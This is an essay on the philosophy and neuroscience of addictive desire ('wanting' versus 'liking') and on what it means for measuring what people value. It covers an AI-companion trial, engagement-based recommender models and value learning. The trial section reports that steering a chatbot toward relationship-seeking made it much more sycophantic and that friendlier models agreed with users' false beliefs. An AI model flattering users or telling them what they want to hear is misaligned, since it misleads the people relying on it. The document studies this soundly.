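Frankfurt explains the difference by distinguishing levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug himself so that he knows what craving is like. The doctor may still have no desire to take the drug, and may even make sure that he can't.

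For Frankfurt, the important kind of second-order desire is the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to move you to act. A doctor who wants to crave a drug only to understand his addicted patients doesn't have one about the drug, but an addict who hates his addiction does. This unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. In Frankfurt's view, he thereby identifies with that desire, so he can sensibly say that the craving is a force other than his own, even though it is literally his desire.

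Frankfurt calls the other addict a wanton, meaning someone with no second-order volitions. All animals and very young children are wantons, and perhaps some adults are too. A wanton can be clever and plan at length how to get the drug. He may also want to refrain from taking it, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on.

Frankfurt later adds a third man, who has the same irresistible craving and is delighted with it. If the craving began to fade, this willing addict would try to revive it.

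Frankfurt does not say how much each man enjoys the drug, but suppose they all enjoy it equally. Recordings of their dopamine systems would show the same "wanting" in all three, and they would give the same ratings of pleasure and take the drug equally often. From these records alone, an observer could not tell which of them approved of his craving.

Some measurement might still tell the three addicts apart, because the unwilling addict's volition is a state of his mind, and presumably of his brain. But a researcher would first have to identify the brain state that was the volition, and the obvious way is to ask people about their cravings or watch what they do about them. The willing addict would try to restore a fading craving, and the unwilling one would accept a treatment that removed his. What people do to change a desire is therefore better evidence of whether they reflectively endorse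 it than what they do when it moves them. This evidence isn't conclusive, since someone may enter a clinic only because a court ordered it.

The example also depends on a craving that nobody could resist. Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, argue that real cravings are very hard but not impossible to resist. They point to addicted anaesthetists and airline pilots, who are remarkably good at giving up when they face dismissal for failing random drug tests. If addicts can resist their cravings, an unwilling addict will probably take the drug less often than a willing one, and a long enough record of their behaviour would show the difference. A single relapse would still look the same as a willing addict's ordinary dose.

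An observer cannot discover whether the wanton approves of his craving, because he has no attitude toward it. He may answer if someone asks him, but he may have formed that answer only because of the question.

### Valuing and desiring

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that second-order volitions are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict doesn't show which desire represents the person. Someone could want his craving to win, also want it to lose, and not care which of these second-order desires prevailed. He would then be a wanton about his second-order desires, and a third-order desire would raise the same problem.

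Frankfurt anticipated the objection that a series of desires about desires could go on forever. He replies that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, which means deciding that no further question remains. Watson finds this arbitrary, because refusing to go up another level doesn't explain why the level where someone stopped has any authority. And if commitment is what matters, a person can commit to giving up the drug without forming a desire about desires.

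Watson's objection defeats the claim that a desire has special authority just because it is about another desire. Second-order volitions can still be useful as evidence, though. As Watson says, a person's reasons for refraining are also reasons for wanting to be moved by the desire to refrain.

Following Plato, Watson distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, or judging it to be good. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Each desires the act but sees nothing good in it, not even a merit that other considerations outweigh.

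According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. People act unfreely when their desires move them to act against those values.

An urge that someone doesn't value can still give them a reason to act, because leaving it unsatisfied is unpleasant. But Watson points out that this is a reason to get rid of the urge, and a tranquilliser or a cold shower might do that just as effectively as satisfying it. We could therefore ask someone with an addiction whether they would still see any point in taking the drug if a pill removed the craving completely. Someone who says no wants relief from the craving and has given no sign of valuing the drug itself.

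In Watson's view, the appetite for activities like eating and sex is part of what people value about them. People value eating partly because they get hungry. If someone abolished hunger and kept everyone well nourished on tasteless capsules, most people would think they had lost something. An observer who ignored "wanting" entirely would therefore misjudge much of ordinary life.

Valuing, as Watson defines it, is hard to observe. Values must sometimes move people, since we would doubt a man who claimed to value sobriety but never felt any inclination towards it. But a person may do the same thing because they value it or because they merely desire it. Watson also concedes that it is "something of a fiction" that most people have a coherent plan of life they could describe.

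### Schroeder's reward theory of desire

Frankfurt and Watson assume that a craving is a desire. Some philosophers have tried to determine what a desire is by studying the brain.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder starts with three things that usually go together: people try to get what they desire, they are pleased when they get it, and getting it acts as a reward. He treats the third as essential and the other two as usual effects of desire. On his theory, desiring something consists in the brain's learning system treating it as a reward and using it to reinforce whatever led to it. A review of the book in Metapsychology describes the signal on which the theory rests as a release of dopamine.

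According to the review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder's argument begins with the idea that an everyday word can refer to something whose nature scientists have yet to discover. People used the word "water" long before anyone knew the chemistry of water. Rewarding someone ordinarily means giving them something they desire. So if the science of learning reveals what reward is, it should also reveal what desire is.

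The reviewer objects that "reward" changes meaning halfway through. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person has earned or consciously worked for, which needn't be true of whatever reinforces a rat's behaviour. This is a good objection to the argument, but the theory might still be right if it explains desire better than its rivals.

The theory implies that all three of Frankfurt's addicts desire the drug if their brains treat it as a reward, even if the unwilling addict hates it. He desires to be sober only if his learning system would treat sobriety as a reward too. On this theory, sincerely judging that he should stop isn't by itself a desire to stop.

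The theory also distinguishes how strongly a person is pulled toward something from how strongly they desire it. If an electrode made someone work harder for a drug without changing what their brain treated as a reward, it would not have strengthened their desire for the drug.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, places desire in the system's prediction that something will be rewarding, rather than in how the system treats it when it arrives, as Schroeder does. The difference could matter for the salt-deprived rats. Before they had tasted salt in their new state, their brains were presumably already disposed to treat it as a reward, so on Schroeder's version they desired it. On Pober's version, whether they desired it depends on what counts as a prediction, since the value they had stored from earlier tastes was negative but they may have worked out a new one.

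### "Wanting" as a desire without a judgement

Holton and Berridge argue that "wanting" is a real desire with no essential connection to what a person believes is pleasant or good. Holton, a philosopher, persuaded Berridge to leave out the quotation marks in their joint work. Many desires depend on beliefs. For example, someone who wants a holiday in St Petersburg may lose that desire after deciding that Moscow would be more interesting. A craving usually persists even when the person believes the drug will harm them. It also isn't a desire for the drug as a means to pleasure, so it can persist after the person learns that the drug is no longer pleasant.

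They explain how such a desire could arise by imagining an animal that eats many kinds of food. It could form beliefs about which foods are good for it and then choose among them. But it would be simpler if each good meal directly strengthened its desire for that food. In their model, one system keeps a running average of how good each food has been:

meanₙ₊₁ = meanₙ + (1/(n + 1)) × (Vₙ₊₁ − meanₙ)

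Here n is the number of earlier samples, and Vₙ₊₁ is the value of the latest one. If nine samples of a food have averaged 4 and the tenth is worth 14, the average rises by (14 − 4)/10 = 1, from 4 to 5. The system sends this change to a second system, which adds it to the desire for whatever the animal is eating at the time. Holton and Berridge think dopamine carries the signal.

The second system has no way to check the signal, so a drug that releases dopamine directly can corrupt it. Suppose each dose of a drug is worth 1 to the animal but adds a false 0.5 to the signal. The first dose sets the desire at 1.5. Later doses leave the average at 1, but each adds another 0.5 to the desire, which reaches 11 after 20 doses. The brain would then contain an accurate record of how good the drug had been and a desire 11 times as strong as that record justifies.

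These numbers are only an illustration, and Holton and Berridge don't insist on the details of the model. They have better evidence for its main prediction, that a drug can cause a lasting increase in desire that appears only in response to a cue. In an experiment by Cindy Wyvell, rats were injected with amphetamine and then went ten days without it. When they heard a sound that had accompanied sugar, they pressed a lever twice as often as rats that had never had the drug.

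A craving can also lead people to pursue something other than the drug. Some cocaine users search for white specks that turn out to be sugar or pebbles, and some smokers would rather puff on a cigarette without nicotine than receive nicotine through a vein. It isn't obvious what these people desire, let alone what would satisfy them.

On this account, an unwilling addict who says that he wants the drug but sees nothing good in it may be describing his state accurately. Holton and Berridge add that his craving works more like an intention, leading to action unless he stops it, and that he doesn't usually weigh it against his other desires when he decides what to do. Counting the craving as one of his preferences, weighted by its strength, would therefore misrepresent it.

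### "Wanting" as a goal

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Liking versus Wanting* that "wantings" are goals or intentions. He decided not to revise this draft because it overlapped with Holton and Berridge's work.

Carruthers gives the everyday example of solitaire, which he often plays as a break from writing. After a few games he decides that the next will be the last, then finds he has started another. By then he may be bored. He doesn't expect to enjoy the game or even winning it, and he isn't dreading his work. He thinks people usually adopt a goal by imagining an outcome and finding it attractive, but that a cue can also set a goal directly.

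Carruthers supports this with a 2007 experiment by Lau and Passingham. When participants saw a square, they had to judge whether a word was concrete or abstract, and when they saw a diamond, they had to judge whether it had two syllables. Just before this shape appeared, the researchers flashed a smaller square or diamond. Participants were slower and made more mistakes when the smaller shape was the cue for the other task and they couldn't see it. Carruthers concludes that the unseen shape had given them a second goal, although they had no reason to look forward to counting syllables. The experiment is reasonable evidence that goals can form this way, but he acknowledges that it is very different from addiction.

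Someone who can't inject a drug may snort it instead. This flexibility counts against the habit theory, but it fits his account. His account also explains why people with an addiction are distressed when they can't get the drug, since people are often upset when they can't achieve a goal.

Carruthers thinks that a cue sets a goal because the brain has stored the outcome as rewarding, but the lever that attracted the salt-deprived rats had never led to anything rewarding. Intentions are also supposed to be consistent with each other. Someone who intends both to stay sober tonight and to take heroin tonight has contradictory plans, but people often plan to stay sober while craving heroin. Holton and Berridge's view that a craving falls somewhere between a desire and an intention fits that case better.

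If Carruthers is right, the unwilling addict can pursue the drug as a goal without seeing any value in it. A goal is weak evidence of what someone cares about. For example, a volunteer can have the goal of counting syllables just because an experimenter asked.

### What is good for the addict

Even if the unwilling addict really desires the drug, getting it may not be good for him. Whether it is depends on what makes a person's life go well for them, which is what theories of welfare try to explain.

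Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain. Their obvious measure is felt pleasure, added up over a whole life. They can ignore a strong "wanting" that brings little pleasure, which is a clear advantage in cases of addiction. They would say that the unwilling addict is worse off than the willing one only if he feels worse, as he probably does.

Suppose the unwilling addict can never quit, but a pill would stop him from minding his addiction. He would become a wanton, taking as much heroin as before but with less misery. A hedonist has to call that an improvement, whereas Frankfurt would say the man was no longer a person in the sense that matters. Many people would hesitate to give him the pill, which suggests they care about more than how he feels. A hedonist could reply that they hesitate because, in real life, an addict who minds is more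 likely to quit and feel better later.

Watson also questions whether pleasure is good regardless of what someone takes pleasure in. If the squash player would enjoy injuring his opponent, it isn't obvious that his enjoyment would be good at all.

Unfelt "liking" is a harder case for hedonists. They usually value pleasure for how it feels, so an unfelt reaction would have no more value than a knee-jerk. But Carruthers argues that pleasure is a way of representing something as good, not a special quality of feeling, and that it needn't involve the concept of goodness. If so, a brain might represent sugar as good without any feeling, and a hedonist who accepted his account would need a reason to count only the felt cases. It seems more sensible for the hedonist to insist on feeling, because a representation of something as good can be mistaken, and it would be odd to treat a possible mistake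 as what makes a life go well.

Hedonists still have good reason to measure "liking", because it may be evidence of feelings that someone cannot report. According to Holton and Berridge, people seem to suppress the facial reactions to taste after early infancy, but these reactions can return in people with Alzheimer's disease. When someone can no longer say whether they enjoy their meals, their face may be the best evidence available.

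Desire theorists hold that people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. "Wanting" seems the natural measure for this view, and Holton and Berridge's argument supports using it. If a craving is a real desire for the drug itself, and stronger desires count for more, then a dose of heroin does the unwilling addict a great deal of good. The view is attractive because it relies on what moves the person, not on what other people think he should want.

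Nobody thinks that drowning her child would do the mother in Watson's example any good, so a desire theorist needs to say which desires count. The theorist could follow Frankfurt and count only desires the person wants to be moved by, or follow Watson and count only those that reflect what the person judges worthwhile. On either view, the unwilling addict is better off without the drug, and the willing addict may be better off with it. Someone who measured only felt pleasure and "wanting" could not apply either restriction.

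Both restrictions leave out too much if a theorist applies them to everyone. Toddlers have no second-order volitions and no considered view of a good life, but getting some of what they want is surely good for them.

Objective theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, neither wanting nor liking measures welfare as a whole. This explains how a willing addict who has lost his health and his friends can be badly off even though he insists that he is fine. It also fits the dopamine-depleted rats, which needed food although they never sought it. The main difficulty is that a person might have all of these goods and care about none of them, and it is hard to believe that such a life would be good for them.

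Wanting and liking can still matter to an objective theorist. Enjoyment may be on the theorist's list of goods, and Watson's example of the tasteless capsules suggests that some good things, such as a good dinner, partly consist in having an appetite for them.

### When reflection goes wrong

Reflection can also be a poor guide to what is good for someone. Frankfurt accepts that people may form second-order volitions without serious thought and may deceive themselves about them. His theory concerns which desires a person identifies with, and these can be bad ones.

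Other people may also have imposed a judgement on the person who holds it. Watson describes a man who believes that his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no reason to satisfy them. The man is estranged from those desires by Frankfurt's test, and doesn't value them by Watson's. But many people would say that the belief about the devil is what is foreign to him. Similarly, if Heath's patient B-19 had come to share Heath's opinion of homosexuality, asking him for his considered wishes would only have produced that opinion again.

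Watson tries to separate values from attitudes that come only from upbringing. Someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it after they stop seeing any reason to stay married, and Watson would not call that aversion a value. But if the person still believes what they were taught, his test counts the attitude as a value, even if it came only from their upbringing.

A craving can also change the judgement itself. Watson notes that some desires make their objects seem worthwhile only while the desire lasts. Levy (2018), in *Addiction*, argues that a change of judgement explains many relapses. On his belief oscillation hypothesis, the ordinary processes by which people update their beliefs can lead an abstinent addict to judge, for a while, that they have most reason to take the drug. If he is right, many people who relapse would sincerely say at that moment that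 they approve of taking it. An observer can guard against this by relying on judgements that a person holds both before and after the craving. This works for temporary changes, but not for the man who fears the devil, because his judgement stays the same from day to day.

The best defence of reflection is that people can correct its mistakes by reflecting further. Watson argues that nobody can step back from all their values at once, because they would have nothing left to judge them by. Someone who begins to doubt part of their upbringing has to rely on other things they care about. An observer can help by explaining where a belief came from, introducing the person to people who live differently, and asking again a year later.

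Learning that a value came from other people doesn't discredit it, since people also learn kindness from their parents. Suppose that one man still condemns his sexuality, and another his craving for heroin, even after learning where their values came from. An observer who overrules the first man and believes the second is relying on their own view that sex isn't evil and that heroin addiction is usually bad for people. The observer may well be right, but could not have learned this from either man's brain or answers.

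## A four-week trial of AI companions

Companies that run chatbots and social media feeds learn what people value mainly from how much people use a product and from quick ratings of what it produces. They rarely ask people whether they approve of their own desires, then ask again a year later, as an observer who knows someone well can. AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, are a useful test of both signals because someone might keep returning to one after they have stopped enjoying the conversations.

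Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,028 adults in the UK (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). The participants agreed to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third of them had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year.

### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

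Everyone in the trial used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers made it more "relationship-seeking" for some people than for others. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own and shows an interest in getting to know the user. The least relationship-seeking versions were cold and formal.

The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces a reply. Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained a list of numbers, v, that made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it to the activations at one layer, and the second kind more likely when they subtracted it. If the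 activations are normally h, the adjusted activations are:

h + λv

When λ (lambda) is 0, the model behaves as usual. Each participant talked to a version with a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, chosen at random.

Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can talk a chatbot out of them. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

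The researchers also decided at random whether each person would discuss their own emotional life or British politics, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference. In a separate study, 1,506 other people talked to the chatbot in a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

### Changes over four weeks

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Kirk and colleagues treat the ratings of how engaging and likeable it was as "liking". At the end of each week, participants said how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The researchers treat this sadness as a sign of "wanting".

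The table compares people whose chatbot had a positive λ with people whose chatbot had a negative one. The first five rows are averages over the month, and the last comes from the end of the trial.

| Rating | Difference, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

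In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Less than half of that change came from people getting bored with the relationship-seeking chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding chatbots rose by about 3.6 points as people got used to them.

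Sadness at parting grew by about 1.9 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. Over the same month, people in every group felt less and less understood, more so with the relationship-seeking chatbots.

The 5.83-point difference in intentions to seek AI companionship is adjusted for people's answers before the trial. The single session had no such effect a month later, so the difference seems to have come from repeated conversations.

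Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, a λ of about 0.5, and people liked the friendliest version less. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, and the median model from 2025 was at about 0.28, fairly close to the peak.

Kirk and colleagues also found that for 23 per cent of participants, liking fell over the month while sadness at parting rose, a pattern they call decoupled dependency. They estimate that one extra person develops it for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. "Dependency" is a strong word for this group, because the classification was based only on the direction of each change. Someone who found the chatbot slightly less engaging and was slightly sorrier to lose it would qualify.

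### Sadness at parting and "wanting"

The trial shows that people's enjoyment of a chatbot and their attachment to it can change in different directions. It is much weaker evidence of a separation between "wanting" and "liking" in the neuroscientific sense.

Both measures were conscious reports, and the researchers took no brain recordings. Sadness at parting is a feeling about a loss, not a pull toward a cue, and people can feel it without any urge to return, just as someone can be sad to finish a novel and never open it again. The trial did not test whether a cue, such as a notification sound, drew people back to the chatbot, or whether repeated conversations made them more responsive to cues, as sensitization would.

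The ratings of "liking" have a similar problem. People who call a conversation engaging partly mean that they want it to continue, so the ratings may measure some motivation as well as pleasure. Participants also rated each conversation after it ended, so the ratings are closer to remembered utility than to a record of how each minute felt.

Ordinary attachment could explain much of the result. Friends and couples often find each other less exciting after a while but would be more upset to part. Kirk and colleagues object that people in a deepening relationship should also feel better understood, whereas these participants felt less understood. That is a fair objection, but people can also become attached to colleagues or neighbours who don't understand them particularly well.

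The trial did include one measure of behaviour. At the end, the researchers said they were about to shut down the servers, and let participants say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44 per cent did it. Those who did had reported far more sadness at parting, so the two measures support each other. However, people with relationship-seeking chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones. Some people may also have said goodbye out of politeness. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

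The researchers paid participants an hourly wage and a bonus for completing each week, so turning up every day was not evidence of "wanting" either. A better test would have been to leave the chatbot available after the payments stopped and count who came back.

Two other trials did follow up with participants afterwards, and neither found that people were unusually drawn to keep using the AI. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 new university students each spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, talking to a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Afterwards, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to keep up the routine, followed by those who had used the chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in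 which 183 people talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

These trials recruited people who had not chosen a companion for themselves, and a strong pull may affect only a minority of users. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants said the relationship felt like a drug they couldn't quit, but also that it had improved their wellbeing and taught them social skills. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online communities devoted to companions, so the interviews can't show how common either experience is. But they record people's own views of their attachment, which the larger trials didn't measure. Someone who compares a relationship to a drug they can't quit probably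 has doubts about wanting it.

### Effects on health and loneliness

Before and after the four weeks, Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on wellbeing, depression and anxiety, loneliness, and contact with family and friends. They combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. People with relationship-seeking chatbots did no better or worse than the others on either score. The estimates were precise enough that a difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

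Relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood slightly more straight after a conversation, but the effect shrank over the month. People who talked about their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. Compared with people in the single-session study, the politics group had improved and the emotions group was about the same, so the researchers suggest that emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a cause of harm. This comparison was not randomised, and it complicates their summary that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit. There is good evidence that making a chatbot friendlier brought no such benefit, but it is less clear that talking to a chatbot at all brought none.

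The student experiment had a similar result. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in a journal, but only those who had texted another student were less lonely two weeks later.

Four weeks is short, and ten minutes a day is much less than a devoted user spends. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again after about a year. People who were still heavily involved with chatbots tended to have lower wellbeing and to spend less time with other people. But the second survey measured chatbot use, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have turned to chatbots more. Chatbot use a year earlier did not directly predict later wellbeing after the researchers accounted for current use.

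*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, reports another year-long study, this one of more than 2,000 adults in four countries. According to Moen's summary on an app maker's website, *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), people who used social chatbots more became lonelier, and lonelier people went on to use them more. But a press release from Durham University Business School, *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem*, reports five studies in which people who found their companion attentive and non-judgmental were less lonely.

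Kirk and colleagues posted their trial as a preprint in December 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the same measures. The short-term improvement in mood is fairly well supported. The long-term harm is uncertain because the studies that lasted a year were not experiments.

### When more engagement means less value

A company that sees people spending longer with its product may conclude that they are getting more out of it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

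Their model describes a person scrolling through a feed of posts or videos. An impulsive self and a deliberate self share control. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, allowing for what the impulsive self is likely to do. The two selves resemble the hot and cold states in Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction, but here control can switch between them with every item.

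Four quantities determine the result. Each item is worth v to the deliberate self, on average, for as long as that self is interested. The time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the deliberate self is still interested, and a probability p that the impulsive self carries on regardless. The expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected net value to the person, S, are:

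T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each equation covers the time when the deliberate self is interested. The second covers the time after that, when the person gets nothing from the feed but hasn't yet managed to leave. If S would be negative, the person doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1, so each item the person really wants to see leaves them 0.5 better off. If q is 0.9, they want to see ten items on average. The table shows what happens when the company changes the feed.

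| Feed | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Original feed (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the deliberate self's interest longer (q = 13/14, p = 0) | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 11 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Most engaging (q = 0.9, p = 5/6) | 15 | 0 |
| Too hard to stop (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds keep the person for 14 items, but one is worth seven times as much to them as the other. A company that measured only the length of a session could not tell them apart. If it kept making the original feed harder to stop, engagement would rise until the feed was worth nothing to the person, who would then abruptly quit. The company in this model wants to make its users happy and isn't greedy, but it measures their happiness by the time they spend.

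In the model, compulsive content can also be valuable. The funniest videos may be both the hardest to stop watching and the most worthwhile, in which case engagement and value can rise together for a while.

The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often real feeds are like this. Kleinberg and colleagues also openly assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones. As with Bernheim and Rangel's cold state, that assumption can be wrong, since someone who ends up laughing at comedy clips for 20 minutes may be glad that the impulsive self took over.

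Engagement can be a misleading measure of what people value even if they have no impulsive self, because a click counts the same whether someone mildly likes an item or loves it (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024, *The Fault in Our Recommendations*). In the paper's model, most people prefer popular items, but a few would get enormous value from niche ones. A company that maximises clicks never shows anyone a niche item. In one version of the model, trying out niche items on each user first would lower engagement by 0.12 per cent and raise the value to users by 53 per cent. The size of that gain depends on the assumption that a very small group cares a great deal, but a company that only counted clicks would have no reason to look for such people.

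### Training on use and training on ratings

A company can train a chatbot on use, by rewarding whatever keeps people talking or brings them back, or on ratings, by asking people which replies they prefer. Use is evidence of decision utility. It rises when conversations get better, but also when people find it harder to stop. Ratings are closer to experienced utility, so they can help distinguish conversations people enjoy from ones they just find hard to stop. But ratings reflect how people feel at the moment they are asked.

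Developers usually collect ratings after a single interaction, which is when the relationship-seeking chatbots had their greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run.

People still found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging at the end of the month, though, so waiting to ask them would not have changed which kind they rated higher. Asking about helpfulness instead would have made more difference, because participants never found the relationship-seeking chatbots more helpful. A developer who asked only about helpfulness would have had no reason to make the chatbot friendlier.

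Ratings can also reward a chatbot for misleading people, because someone who doesn't know that an answer is wrong may sincerely rate it highly. As the researchers turned up the steering vector, the model became more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at a λ of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5. Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, describes similar results from a paper in *Nature*, in which friendlier models made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

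Other drawbacks arise outside the conversation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had used them mainly for work and other practical tasks. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, partly because they asked other people for help with things they would have given to the chatbot. Even accurate ratings of every answer before the experiment would have left out the conversations with other people that these users were missing.

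## An AI system that infers values from brain signals

How much people use a product and how they rate it are both unreliable evidence of what they value. Brain activity might be better evidence, and several researchers have proposed using it, or what neuroscientists know about it, to build value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people value and then act on it. Developers currently train AI systems mostly on the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, but IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, warns that people's actions may not reflect what they desire.

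### Choices fit too many explanations

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test called Less Is More. A child sees one tray with five treats and another with two, and gets the treats from the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand that this gets them fewer treats. Someone who inferred their values from their choices would conclude that they prefer two treats to five.

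Hardly anyone would believe that, but the choices alone can't refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why by separating a person's values from the way the person acts on them. The reward function, R, gives a number for how good each action is in each situation. The planner, p, is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The policy, π, is what the person does in every possible situation. A pair of values and planner explains the behaviour if:

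p(R) = π

Suppose a child always points at the five treats. Each of these explanations fits:

- The child wants more treats but can't help pointing at what they want.
- The child wants fewer treats and is good at getting what they want.
- The child wants more treats and always does whatever is worst for getting them.
- The child doesn't care about treats and points at the fuller tray anyway.

The same is true of any behaviour and any values, because one can always define a planner that ignores the values and produces the behaviour. Watching the child for longer wouldn't help, since the proof holds even if the observer already knows what the child would do in every situation. The possible loss from a wrong guess is also large. If an AI system has no idea which values are the real ones, then whatever it does, there are some values by which its result falls short of the best possible one by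 at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists usually choose the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. By that measure, the explanation in which the child wants more treats is about as simple as one in which the child wants fewer, because reversing both the values and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs. The explanation in which the child wants nothing is even simpler, or nearly so. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to include the size of each of a person's biases, such as how much more irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate than for wine.

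The claim that sensible explanations are more complicated is a conjecture, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. But the argument about minus signs is enough to show that we can't tell from simplicity whether the child wants more treats or fewer.

People nevertheless agree about what the child wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as a mistake. A value learner would need some of these assumptions too.

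### What brain data could add

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which looking inside someone's head would help show what they want. Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting as though he has that pair. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may have called because she wants to win his money and her cards will probably win. Or she may have called because she wants to flatter him by losing and his confidence convinced her that she would. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

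An observer who could follow Alice's reasoning could tell them apart by seeing whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she called because her chances were good or bad. The observer could also watch her play other hands, but would still have to assume something about how sensibly she pursues her goals.

Brain data might similarly help narrow down why someone takes a drug. If a cue increased a smoker's "wanting" but not how much she expected to enjoy a cigarette, we could rule out that she smoked because she expected more pleasure than usual.

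The poker example is easier to interpret than a real brain because Armstrong and Mindermann write Alice's reasoning as a short program whose variables have helpful names, while brain signals have no labels. Researchers needed decades of experiments to show that dopamine was not a pleasure signal, and an AI system that relied on the earlier interpretation would have mistaken dopamine activity for pleasure.

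Even correctly labelling brain activity as "wanting" or "liking" would not settle which one measures what the smoker values. Suppose two value learners have a perfect recording of her brain and agree on the labels. One treats "wanting" as her value and concludes that smoking is worth a great deal to her, while the other treats "liking" as her value and concludes that "wanting" makes her smoke far more than smoking is worth to her. Both predict the same smoking and the same brain activity, so no further recording could show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to the philosopher David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

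Brain data can still be useful once we assume what counts as a mistake. If a choice is a mistake when the person wants something out of proportion to the pleasure they expect, the recording could show which of the smoker's cigarettes were mistakes.

### The brain's reward functions

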